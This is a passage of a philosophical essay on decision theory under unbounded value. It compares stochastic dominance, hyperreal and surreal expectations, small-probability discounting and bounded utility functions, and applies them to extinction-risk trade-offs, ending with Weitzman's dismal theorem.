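Someone who thinks value has no upper limit doesn't have to rank prospects by expected value and accept all 50,000 of the devil's trades. Philosophers have proposed rules that rely only on stochastic dominance, rules that give infinite expected values definite sizes, and rules that ignore very small probabilities.

### Stochastic dominance as the only requirement

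One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of goodness, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates this with two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. The Tails ticket dominates, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Both tickets give a 50 per cent chance of at least $1, but only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2.

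Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement of rationality, so any option that no available alternative dominates is permissible. This rule seems far too weak, because it would permit choosing either a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000 lives or a 0.51 chance of saving ten. The first option does not dominate the second, since it gives a lower chance of saving anyone.

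The rule becomes stronger for people who care about the total value of the world, because they are also uncertain about the background value, which their choice doesn't affect. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any total T, success lifts the world to T if the background value is up to two lives short of it, and failure keeps the world below T if the background value is at T or less than one life above it. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which success makes a difference is twice as wide. If the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of two within three lives, the gamble raises the chance of reaching any given total, so it dominates doing nothing.

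This argument needs a background distribution whose tails thin out no faster than exponentially. A bell curve's tails are too thin, because its density falls by a larger factor with each step away from the centre. Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the total value of the universe meets the requirement. Cosmologists know of no upper limit on the size of a finite universe, and one prior they have suggested for its volume has a very thick tail. Someone unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, and the average will have a tail about as thick as the thickest among them. As the background distribution widens, the ranking by dominance gets closer to the ranking by expected value.

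### Why dominance permits refusing long shots

Tarsney calculates how likely a gain must be to make up for a 50 per cent chance of causing one death. The background in this calculation has exponential tails and a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre.

| Possible gain | Probability needed for higher expected value | Probability needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 25% | 25.2% |
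| 2,000 lives saved | 0.025% | 0.30% |

Dominance requires the gamble for the small gain at almost the same probability as expected value theory does, but for the large gain it requires the gamble only when the probability is twelve times as high as expected value theory requires.

Larger prizes would hardly lower the required probability of 0.30 per cent. With this background, the gamble raises the chance of reaching at least a very low total only if it raises the expected value of 1 − e^(−v/167), where v is the number of lives saved. Causing one death lowers this function by 0.006, so a half chance of doing so lowers its expected value by 0.003. The function is bounded above, even though the value of lives saved is not, so saving any number of lives adds at most 1, and the gain must have a probability of at least 0.3 per cent.

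A similar limit applies to any choice between saving one life for certain and a long shot at saving a huge number. A long shot that succeeds with probability p can't raise the chance of reaching any given total by more than p. Saving one life for certain raises that chance by the probability that the background is less than one life short of the total. If the background is spread over about a billion lives, that probability is roughly one in a billion for totals near the centre of the spread. A long shot much less likely than that can't dominate, however many lives it could save. A 10^−30 chance of enabling 10^52 future lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but the rule still permits saving one person instead.

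Tarsney thinks the real background uncertainty is much wider than a billion lives, so dominance would require us to take some gambles that many people find absurdly risky. He would accept that these gambles are required, because he considers the case for dominance stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

In the opening choice between waiting and acting, the rule produces two risk cutoffs instead of one. Suppose the background has exponential tails and a 95 per cent chance of lying within 30 good futures of its centre. Acting for the tenfold future then dominates if the risk of extinction is below about 85 per cent, and waiting dominates if it is above about 94 per cent. Between those cutoffs, either choice is permissible. If that 95 per cent range is only three good futures either side of the centre, the cutoffs move to 37 and 99.99 per cent, so the rule gives almost no guidance.

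The rule's main drawback is that it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked, which violates completeness. Without background uncertainty, it also violates continuity. For example, saving two lives dominates saving one, and saving one dominates saving none, but no gamble between saving two and saving none dominates saving one for certain. The rule also does not require someone to treat similar gambles consistently when neither option dominates. Finally, it makes the right choice depend on beliefs about distant parts of the universe, which is a problem for separability.

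### Giving infinite expectations a size

Dominance can rank some versions of the St Petersburg game. A game with every prize doubled dominates the ordinary game, and the ordinary game dominates a 50% chance of playing it. All three have infinite expected value, so they are equally good under standard expected value theory.

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) replaces this single infinity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. He objects that bounding utility to avoid infinite expectations also changes how we rank finite options.

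Each hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of ordinary numbers. The sequence 5, 5, 5, … represents 5, and 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number that Ord writes as ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. An endless sum equals the hyperreal represented by its running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

For the St Petersburg game, Ord goes through the whole-number payoffs in order and adds each payoff multiplied by its probability. Payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and the rest contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …, and the nth total is the base-2 logarithm of n, rounded down. The game is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down. If we call this number L, the same method gives:

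- The ordinary game: L
- A half chance of playing it: L/2
- The game with every prize doubled: 2L − 2

The doubled game has a value of 2L − 2 because it has one fewer prize than the ordinary game below any given large payoff. It is still infinitely better than the ordinary game, which is infinitely better than a 50% chance of playing the ordinary game.

These values depend on the order in which one adds the terms. As Ord notes, adding the contributions toss by toss gives the ordinary game a value of ω, which is infinitely many times larger than L. The order can even affect whether an obvious improvement counts as one. Suppose we add one unit to every prize, so the game pays 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. Up to a payoff of 8, the improved game's running total is 2.75 and the original's is 3. Up to a payoff of 9, the totals are 3.875 and 3. The improved game is behind at every power of two from 4 onwards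 and ahead at the positions between them.

Hyperreal arithmetic settles such comparisons with an ultrafilter, a rule for which sets of positions count as "large". The powers of two count as large under some ultrafilters but not others. Under Ord's preferred approach, one game ranks above another only if it does so under every ultrafilter. The improved game therefore does not rank above the original, although it is certain to pay one unit more on the same tosses. Adding toss by toss avoids this problem, but then two games with the same chances of the same payoffs can have different values if we divide up their possible outcomes differently.

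Hyperreal expectations also violate continuity, because any ordinary fraction of L is larger than every finite number. Any ordinary positive chance of a payoff worth ω is also better than the game, because L is so small compared with ω. Ord considers it reasonable either to drop continuity or to restate it with infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

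Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, take the second approach, using John Conway's surreal numbers. These include infinite and infinitesimal numbers as well as the real numbers, and they can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided much like ordinary numbers. Suppose three fair coin tosses each pay ω, an infinite number, on heads, and pay 10,000, nothing and −10,000 respectively on tails. Their expected utilities are 0.5ω + 5,000, 0.5ω and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the first ranks highest and the third lowest. Chen and Rubio prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in which both utilities and probabilities can be surreal. Their theory covers only finitely many possible states, so it does not evaluate the St Petersburg game.

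Neither number system makes unbounded value less reckless. For gambles with finitely many finite payoffs, both give essentially the ordinary expected value, so someone who uses either would still accept all the devil's trades. Hyperreals also don't solve Lin's problem from the previous section, because a St Petersburg ticket worth L still ranks above every prize it could yield.

### A lottery that is better than itself

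Paul Christiano's LessWrong post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) shows that the difficulty doesn't come from the choice of numbers. It assumes a series of outcomes in which a 50% chance of each outcome is better than getting the previous one for certain. Saving 1, 3, 9, 27, … lives is such a series for someone who ranks options by expected lives saved.

Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one person, a 1/8 chance of saving three, a 1/16 chance of saving nine, and so on. Each outcome is improved by replacing it with an even chance of saving nobody or saving the next number in the series. Saving nobody becomes an even chance of saving nobody or one, saving one becomes an even chance of saving nobody or three, and so on.

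The new lottery has a 1/4 chance of saving one person, which comes from the old chance of saving nobody, and a 1/8 chance of saving three, which comes from the old chance of saving one. The chance of saving nobody is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is again 1/2. All the probabilities are the same as before, so if improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, this lottery is better than itself.

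The proof doesn't assume that a utility function exists, or that preferences are complete or transitive. Christiano derives a stronger result when outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a lottery that saves one life with probability 1/2, loses three with probability 1/4, saves nine with probability 1/8, loses 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than doing nothing. If we instead leave the first outcome alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first outcome and every pair are better than doing nothing. So the same lottery seems both worse and better than doing nothing.

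Each unbounded rule violates one of the assumptions. Ord's method gives the first lottery a single value, so under it infinitely many improvements do not always improve the whole. Under a rule based on stochastic dominance, the series does not exist, because with any fixed background there is some number of lives so large that no 50% chance of saving more dominates saving that number for certain. Several commenters on the post suggest excluding lotteries with infinitely many outcomes instead. Christiano doubts that this keeps the spirit of unbounded utility. He thinks someone committed to unbounded utility might do better to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

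### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this rule is to drop every outcome less likely than a set threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and take the expected value. Under this rule, with a threshold of 1 per cent, only the first six prizes in the St Petersburg game count, and the game is worth about $6.10.

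Kosonen lists some proposed thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chooses about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Monton thinks the threshold is up to each individual, but Kosonen finds this less plausible when the question is which prospects are ethically better.

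A more basic problem is that the result depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers an even chance of ten happy years. If we count this as one outcome, its probability is far above the threshold. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, and if we count each way separately, each has a tiny probability and the rule ignores them all. Beckstead and Thomas add a case in which a person's lifespan could be any length between zero and one year, chosen at random. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so any threshold above zero leaves nothing to evaluate.

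Grouping outcomes that are equally good helps with the devil's offer but not with the random lifespan. It also leaves a conflict with dominance, because the rule treats a chance of winning $1 million as no better than nothing when the probability is below the threshold. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves that case, but Kosonen describes another in which the rule still violates dominance. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100. Prospect A pays $10 for numbers 1 to 50, $100 for 51, and nothing for the rest. Prospect B is the same except that it pays $100 for 50 as well. With a threshold of 3 per cent, the rule ignores the $100 prize in both prospects and values A at $5.05 and B at $5. It therefore prefers A, although B pays more for 50 and the same for every other number.

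Tail discounting avoids these problems. It orders the possible outcomes from worst to best and trims the same small probability from each end. It then takes the expected value of what remains, and uses the trimmed tails only to break ties. In the machine example, trimming 3 per cent from each end gives both prospects a value of about $5.11, and the tie-breaker favours B. The method also handles the random lifespan, because it trims only the shortest and longest lives. The St Petersburg game is worth about $6.84 with 1 per cent trimmed from each end.

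Tail discounting still leaves a jump at the threshold. If we trim 1 per cent from each end, a 1 per cent chance of saving any number of lives, and otherwise none, is worse than saving one life for certain. But if the chance is 1.0001 per cent, a large enough number of lives makes the gamble better than any given finite good. Under a bounded function, a slightly lower chance of a much larger payoff is worse only when the smaller payoff is already close to the function's ceiling. Under tail discounting, it can be worse even when the smaller payoff is one life, since a 1.0001 per cent chance of saving one person ranks above a 1 per cent chance of saving a googol people. Beckstead and Thomas call this an especially extreme and implausible form of timidity.

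The rule also discards small chances of disaster. In the choice between waiting and acting, a 0.9 per cent risk of extinction would be given no weight, so even the slightest improvement in the future would justify taking that risk.

Tail discounting also violates the independence axiom. In Kosonen's example, getting nothing is better than an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million. Each option can be made part of a mixture that gives a 2 per cent chance of that option and $1 otherwise. The first mixture then has a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. The second has a 99 per cent chance of $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Trimming 1 per cent from each end removes the loss entirely, so the second mixture ranks higher, however large the loss.

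Someone with these preferences will pay to avoid a free choice, as Lin did. Suppose they hold the second mixture and know that, if the 2 per cent event happens, they can give up the gamble and receive nothing instead. They would do so, which turns their prospect into the first mixture. Because they prefer the second, they will pay a small fee in advance to remove the option. They could keep the second mixture for free by resolving not to give up the gamble, but then they would have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of $1. Kosonen finds that resolution unreasonable too.

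### How the rules compare

| Rule | The St Petersburg game | Reckless? | Expected-utility axiom violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance alone | Better than a half chance of it, but unranked against many certain sums | No, for a fixed background | Completeness, and sometimes continuity |
| Hyperreal expected value | Worth L, or another infinite number if added in a different order | Yes | Continuity, and completeness when ultrafilters disagree |
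| Surreal expected value | Not covered | Yes | Continuity, unless probabilities can be infinitesimal |
| Simple threshold of 1% | Worth about $6.10 | No | Independence |
| Tail discounting of 1% | Worth about $6.84 | No | Independence and continuity |

All of these rules can rank at least some prospects when total welfare is unbounded, but only dominance and discounting avoid recklessness. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as risk-weighted expected utility does, would not prevent recklessness while utility is unbounded, because a large enough payoff can make up for any positive weight, however small.

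The rules that avoid recklessness also weaken the main reason for rejecting a bound, which was that each of the devil's trades seems to be an improvement. With tail discounting, the trade that takes the probability of winning below the threshold is bad, however many years the devil adds. With stochastic dominance, at some point one may refuse a trade, however large the prize.

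## Choosing what the bound applies to, its shape and its height

Bounding utility stops the devil's trades without discarding small probabilities or leaving prospects unranked, but someone who accepts a bound must still decide which quantity levels off, how quickly it does so and how high the bound is. People who agree that utility is bounded can therefore disagree about how much risk of extinction a better future is worth.

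### One person's consumption or lifetime

The narrowest bound applies to the utility that one person gets from a year's consumption. Further spending adds less and less utility, and the total never exceeds some maximum. This limits the risk worth taking to make people richer, but not the risk worth taking to make lives longer or more numerous.

Suppose a year of life has a utility of 1 − 1/c, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is neither good nor bad. Someone who consumes ten times that level gets 0.9 a year. Greater wealth can raise this to at most 1, so it cannot justify a risk of extinction above 10 per cent. But if success would create ten times as many people with the same consumption, total utility would rise tenfold, and the highest justifiable risk would be 90 per cent, the same as with no bound.

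A broader bound applies to the welfare of a whole life. Beckstead and Thomas cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for the classic statement of the view that extra years of happy life have bounded value. They doubt this view, and find bounds even less plausible for other goods. If Williams is right, the devil's later tickets are bad deals, because the prize is more years of one person's life. But the devil could instead offer tickets whose prize is lives saved, and a limit on the value of each life doesn't limit their total value. A total utilitarian can accept this bound without changing anything else in the view, because it doesn't affect how the value of different lives is added up.

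### The number of people

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the thought that an increase in population is worth more when there are few people than when there are many. Principles that follow this thought are known as variable-value views. They behave like total utilitarianism for small populations and like average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their average welfare, for large ones. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later proposed a fully specified version. As Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, present it, the value of a population of n people is

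f(n) × average welfare,

where f never falls as n grows. If f(n) = n, this is total utilitarianism, and if f is constant, it is average utilitarianism. The formula avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f is bounded.

For example, let f(n) be n/(n + k), with k set at 10 billion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a value of ½ × 100 = 50. A population with a welfare of 1 per person has a value below 1, however large it is, so it can never be better than the first population.

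With this function, however, adding good lives can make things worse. An extra person improves a population only if their welfare is higher than the population's current value, which is 50 in the example. Adding 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 would lower the value from 50 to about 34. Adding a million people whose lives are bad, with a welfare of −10, would lower it only to 49.997. On this view, adding the million bad lives is therefore better than adding the 10 billion good ones. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion.

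Bossert and colleagues prove that a wide class of variable-value principles must accept either this conclusion or the Repugnant one. Their proof needs one extra condition: roughly, inequalities within a given group stop mattering once the population around it is large enough. Under the same condition, any principle in this class that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must also sometimes count adding good lives as a change for the worse.

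Raising k makes these results rarer, but it also brings the view closer to total utilitarianism. Suppose 100 trillion people will live, with lives that are on average twice as good as an excellent life today. If k is below 100 trillion, the view implies that the world would have been better without one of today's excellent lives. If k is 100 trillion, it takes about 1.01 trillion people with a welfare of 1 to outweigh 10 billion with a welfare of 100, compared with 1 trillion under total utilitarianism. So if k is high enough for good lives to improve a world with a large and prosperous future, a variable-value view hardly differs from total utilitarianism for populations of ordinary size.

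Variable-value views also leave value unbounded if lives can get better without limit. With k back at 10 billion, increasing everyone's welfare from 100 to 1,000 raises the value from 50 to 500, which justifies a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Beckstead (2013) argues against the idea that additional lives have diminishing value, but counts it among the strongest objections to his thesis that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important.

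### Total welfare

Bounded total utilitarianism covers richer, longer and more numerous lives at once. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from a research group that studies the long-run future, writes the view as

V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where each v is one possible person's welfare and people who never exist count as 0. Here V is value itself and not just utility, but the ranking of prospects is the same. Adding a good life always raises V, so the view avoids the sadistic conclusion.

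The formula doesn't specify whose welfare the total includes. It could cover the whole universe or only what humanity adds. If it covers the whole universe, and there is so much welfare elsewhere that everything humanity could add is small compared with the scale on which the curve bends, then humanity's options all lie on a short, nearly straight piece of the curve, and the bounded function ranks them almost as an unbounded one would. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) concludes that a bound matters in practice mainly when it applies to the difference humanity makes, but adds that such views violate stochastic dominance.

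Another choice is whether to subtract bad things from good things before or after applying the function. Suppose the function is 1 − e^(−x/2), where e is about 2.718, and that one future has ten units of good and one of bad, while another has five of good and none of bad.

- Subtracting first gives the mixed future a total of 9 and a score of 0.99. The purely good future scores 0.92.
- Applying the function to good and bad separately gives the mixed future 0.99 − 0.39 = 0.60. The purely good future again scores 0.92.

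Bounded total utilitarianism subtracts the bad from the good before applying the bound, so it ranks futures in the same order as their totals. Forethought finds this implausible in one respect, because a tiny change in the balance can move a future from one end of the scale towards the other. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel out many galaxies of happiness, adding one happy solar system could make the whole future count as excellent. Bounding good and bad separately avoids this but makes small amounts of bad decisive. Suppose one solar system's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and bad things count in the same way. A civilisation spread over 10^22 stars would then lose half of the achievable value if only one of those systems were bad.

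### A separate cap for each ideal

The philosopher Larry Temkin considers a different kind of bound in *Rethinking the Good*. His capped model treats the goodness of an outcome as the sum of its scores on several ideals, such as welfare and equality, and gives each ideal a maximum score. He compares this to gymnastics, where judges used to mark each part of a performance out of a fixed maximum. The model can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because an outcome with a vast number of barely good lives can score no more than the maximum for welfare and may score badly on the other ideals.

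The maximum scores don't have to be equal. Someone who cares more about welfare than equality could give welfare up to 70 points and equality up to 30. The maximums also don't have to be hard caps, since each score could approach its maximum without reaching it.

When welfare and equality have separate caps, making people worse off for nobody's benefit can raise the total score. Suppose everyone in an enormous population has the same low but positive welfare. The population's size brings its welfare score close to the cap of 70, and it gets all 30 points for equality. If most people's welfare then rises by different amounts and the rest stay as they were, the welfare score can hardly rise, but the equality score might fall to 10. The total would drop from about 100 to about 80, although the change is good for most people and bad for no one.

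A defender could try giving different levels of welfare their own caps, for instance 10 points for poor lives, 20 for middling lives and 40 for excellent ones. A very large population with many lives of each kind would then score about 70. Raising everyone to the excellent level would reduce the score to 40. A capped model doesn't need separate caps for each level, but the first problem arises even without them. Bounded total utilitarianism has neither problem, because it always ranks a higher sum of welfare above a lower one.

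### The size of the universe

If the universe contains only so much matter and time, value may already be bounded. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* that our choices can affect only a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nobody can ever reach anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light years away. Matter and energy within that distance will eventually be spread too thinly to support life or computation. A finite region with finite energy can also store only a finite amount of information, so it has a finite number of distinguishable states, and the best of them can be only finitely many steps above the worst.

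This applies even to someone who says that one good is infinitely better than another. The mass of the Milky Way would make at most about 3 × 10^45 blueberries. Within the Milky Way, a person who prefers one banana to any number of blueberries therefore makes the same choices, when outcomes are certain, as someone who values a banana at slightly more than 3 × 10^45 blueberries. Their choices can differ when gambles are involved, because the second person would prefer a blueberry to a small enough chance of a banana. Sandberg and Manheim reply that the probability of an event is irrelevant to decisions if no evidence could convince someone that the event had happened.

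A ceiling this high changes few rankings. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 4 × 10^40 human bodies. Suppose utility is proportional to the number of happy people up to that maximum, and the safe option is a world of 10 billion happy people. Trying to fill the galaxy would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of success was above one in 4 × 10^30. The physical limit caps the number of people, but each additional life below the cap still adds the same utility. Someone who wants to reject such gambles needs a utility function that levels off far below the physical maximum.

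### How the curve levels off

The simplest bounded function is a hard cap, min(x, L), which equals x up to L and stays at L after that. Smoother options include 1 − e^(−x/L), x/(x + k) and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x/L), which is Forethought's example. If the hard cap is divided by L and k is set equal to L, all four functions have a ceiling of 1 and the same initial slope, so they treat small totals almost identically.

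| Function | Share of ceiling at L | At 3L | At 10L | Payoff at which the devil's trades stop being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, min(x, L)/L | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.999L |
| tanh(x/L) | 76.2% | 99.5% | 99.9999996% | 3.8L |
| 1 − e^(−x/L) | 63.2% | 95.0% | 99.995% | 6.9L |
| x/(x + L) | 50% | 75% | 90.9% | 899L |

The last column shows the payoff above which a tenfold increase no longer makes up for a 0.1 per cent fall in probability. That payoff is about 130 times as large with x/(x + L) as with the exponential, although the two functions have the same ceiling and initial slope.

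The hard cap gives no value to improvements above L. Suppose L is ten good futures and a civilisation already has 20. The cap gives it no reason to prefer 1,000 good futures, even if it could get them without risk or sacrifice, and no reason to prevent a disaster that would destroy half of what it has. Using total welfare to break ties would rank 1,000 good futures above 20, but it would violate continuity, because the improvement would still not be worth any risk, however small, of falling below ten.

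With the other three functions, utility rises with every increase in welfare, though sometimes only very slightly. On the exponential, going from 30L to 31L justifies an extinction risk of at most about six in 100 trillion. At that level, the exponential hardly differs from a hard cap if the choice involves even a little risk, but it still ranks the better outcome higher if there is none.

The smooth functions also differ in how caution changes as the total grows. With the exponential, a person is equally cautious about a gamble of fixed size at any total. With x/(x + k), they become less cautious about such a gamble as the total grows. With tanh, they are almost neutral about risk at first and become more cautious. For negative totals, tanh has a floor and the exponential doesn't, which matters when some futures are worse than extinction.

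For consumption, economists commonly use a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. The name means that a person's attitude to gambling a given percentage of their consumption is the same at every level of consumption. The formula is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) if γ is not 1, and u(c) = ln c if γ = 1.

A higher gamma means greater aversion to risk. The extra utility from one more unit of consumption is c^(−γ), so with a gamma of 2, doubling consumption cuts that extra utility to a quarter. The economist Charles Jones notes that these functions are bounded when gamma is 2 or more, but they are bounded above for any gamma greater than 1. When gamma is 2, for example, the formula gives −1/c, which rises towards 0 but never reaches it.

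The negative numbers are harmless, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. But utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction counted as zero consumption, no gain could justify any risk of it. The usual remedy is to add a constant. Let c₀ be the consumption at which life is neither good nor bad, set its utility to 0 and give extinction the same utility. The share of the ceiling reached at consumption c is then

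1 − (c₀/c)^(γ−1).

At ten times the neutral level of consumption, utility reaches 68 per cent of its upper bound if gamma is 1.5, 90 per cent if it is 2 and 99 per cent if it is 3. The function 1 − 1/c from the first example has a gamma of 2. So does x/(x + k), if x + k is treated as consumption and k as the neutral level. Which gamma best fits people's choices is an empirical question.

### The highest risk that any gain can justify

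The cutoff of 1 − 1/k from the first section assumes that the safe option has a utility of 1. More generally, suppose the safe option leads to x for certain, and the risky option leads to y, or to catastrophe, with a utility of 0, with probability p. The risky option ranks at least as high as the safe one when

(1 − p) × u(y) ≥ u(x), or equivalently p ≤ 1 − u(x)/u(y).

As y grows, u(y) rises towards the ceiling, U, so the cutoff rises towards

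1 − u(x)/U.

No gain, however large, can justify a risk greater than the share of the utility ceiling that the safe option doesn't reach.

For the exponential function, the limit is e^(−x/L), which is 36.8 per cent if the safe option gives L, 13.5 per cent at 2L and 5.0 per cent at 3L. Fairly modest gains bring the acceptable risk close to this limit. Starting from L, doubling the total justifies a risk of up to 26.9 per cent. A tenfold increase justifies up to 36.8 per cent, and a millionfold increase would add almost nothing to that. With x/(x + k), the limit falls more slowly as the safe option improves, from 50 per cent at k to 33 per cent at 2k and 25 per cent at 3k.

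The curve from the first section is an exponential with L at about 1.44 good futures, so its cutoff can never exceed 50 per cent. The formula also shows that a bound makes people more cautious the better their safe option is. A civilisation expecting a poor future could reasonably take a gamble that a flourishing one should refuse, even with the same utility function and the same prize.

### Testing the height on a good future

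The same calculation works in reverse. The amount of risk someone would accept for the best imaginable future implies how close the safe future is to the ceiling. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* defines amounts of value this way. One future is more than twice as good as another exactly when a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain.

Both Forethought essays apply this to a future they call Common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. Cooperation has replaced war, nature has recovered, and there is little suffering among animals or non-biological beings. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports its authors' intuition that this utopia for certain is at least as good as a 0.1 per cent chance of any other future, however good, with painless extinction otherwise.

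That intuition rules out unbounded utility, but it only weakly limits how high the bound can be, because it requires only that the utility of Common-sense utopia reach a thousandth of the bound. The table shows what stricter limits on risk would imply if utility follows the exponential.

| Highest extinction risk that any better future could justify | Common-sense utopia's share of the ceiling | L, measured in Common-sense utopias |
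|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 100 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.44 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 95% | 0.33 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.14 |

Most people who share the intuition about a 99.9 per cent risk would probably also refuse a 99 per cent risk, and many would refuse 50 per cent, so their judgements support a much lower ceiling than the original test requires. Forethought gives illustrative scores for Common-sense utopia on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. It scores 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded view, because so much of the universe remains unused. Giving up a certain Common-sense utopia for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 20 per cent on the bounded view, or below 99.99 per cent on the unbounded view.

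If L is far above any total at stake, the bound has almost no effect. With L at a million Common-sense utopias, a gamble that would turn one into ten has a cutoff of 89.99996 per cent, compared with 90 per cent under unbounded utility. If L is very low, the world may already be near the ceiling, and survival then matters little. A world that has already secured a total of 3L can gain at most another 5 per cent of the ceiling. As Forethought observes, a bound can make avoiding extinction the overriding priority only if it falls between these extremes. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, and high enough that ours hasn't done so yet.

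The intuition about Common-sense utopia may be unreliable, since a future that fills a galaxy doesn't feel billions of times larger than one that fills a solar system. Forethought suggests another bias, similar to how people get used to good fortune. A future just within reach seems to offer nearly everything we could want, but people living in it might see plenty of room for improvement. Both biases would lead us to set the ceiling too low, so they are reasons to choose a somewhat higher L than first seems right.

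Someone unsure about the height could average the scores that different views give. Forethought illustrates this with three equally likely views, two of which score Common-sense utopia at 0.8 and one at 0.0001. The average is about 0.53, which implies a cutoff of about 47 per cent for a gamble on the best feasible future. But this assumes that the views agree on the size of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future, which makes the result depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using this method would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices whose effects hadn't changed, which Forethought considers absurd.

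### A coin toss decided by one second

A low upper bound on utility produces extreme risk aversion once payoffs get close to it. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with two prospects that depend on the same fair coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Prospect B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10^10 happy years are close enough to the ceiling, B's additional happy years on heads add less utility than its extra second of misery on tails takes away. Prospect A then ranks higher, even though B offers 10^70 times as many happy years. Each outcome has a one-half chance, so the case involves no tiny probabilities that might confuse our intuitions.

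Whether a function has this implication depends a great deal on its shape. Suppose a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good. A hard cap ranks A higher if L is 10 billion years or less. The exponential ranks A higher only if L is below about 270 million years, and x/(x + k) only if k is below about 18 years. But every bounded function has the same kind of implication when the payoffs are large enough, so raising the ceiling doesn't avoid the example. A defender can still choose a function that has the implication only for payoffs of a size about which our intuitions are weak.

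The same test works for whole futures. Suppose the exponential and x/(x + k) are both set so that Common-sense utopia reaches 80 per cent of the ceiling, which makes L about 0.62 utopias and k exactly 0.25. Suppose also that the utopia lasts a million years, and that an hour of misery is as bad as an hour of life there is good. On tails, humanity goes extinct, and in one of the two prospects a single person suffers for an extra hour before the extinction. With the exponential, once heads yields roughly 30 utopias, sparing that person the hour is worth more than any further improvement on heads. With x/(x + k), this happens only once heads yields roughly 5 × 10^19 utopias.

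The trade-off is that the slower curve, x/(x + k), is less cautious. Both functions allow a risk of extinction of up to 20 per cent when the safe option is one Common-sense utopia. When the safe option is ten of them, the exponential allows a risk of about one in ten million, but x/(x + k) allows 2.4 per cent. Someone who finds 2.4 per cent too high for a civilisation that already has so much should prefer the exponential, but must then accept that an hour of one person's misery can outweigh an even chance of a vastly larger future.

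## Deciding whether badness has a lower limit

A utility function can have an upper bound without having a lower one. CRRA utility with gamma above 1, for example, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Anyone who accepts an upper bound must decide separately whether there is a lowest possible utility and, if so, how far below extinction it lies. Economists have argued about this mainly when discussing climate change, and philosophers when discussing futures full of suffering.

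### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that CRRA utility can make the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. His model compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage.

Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve of known width. Very low consumption would be terrible, but it is so unlikely that expected utility is finite. If gamma is 2, each fall of 1 in the logarithm multiplies the loss by about 2.7, but the probability shrinks by a factor that grows with each fall.

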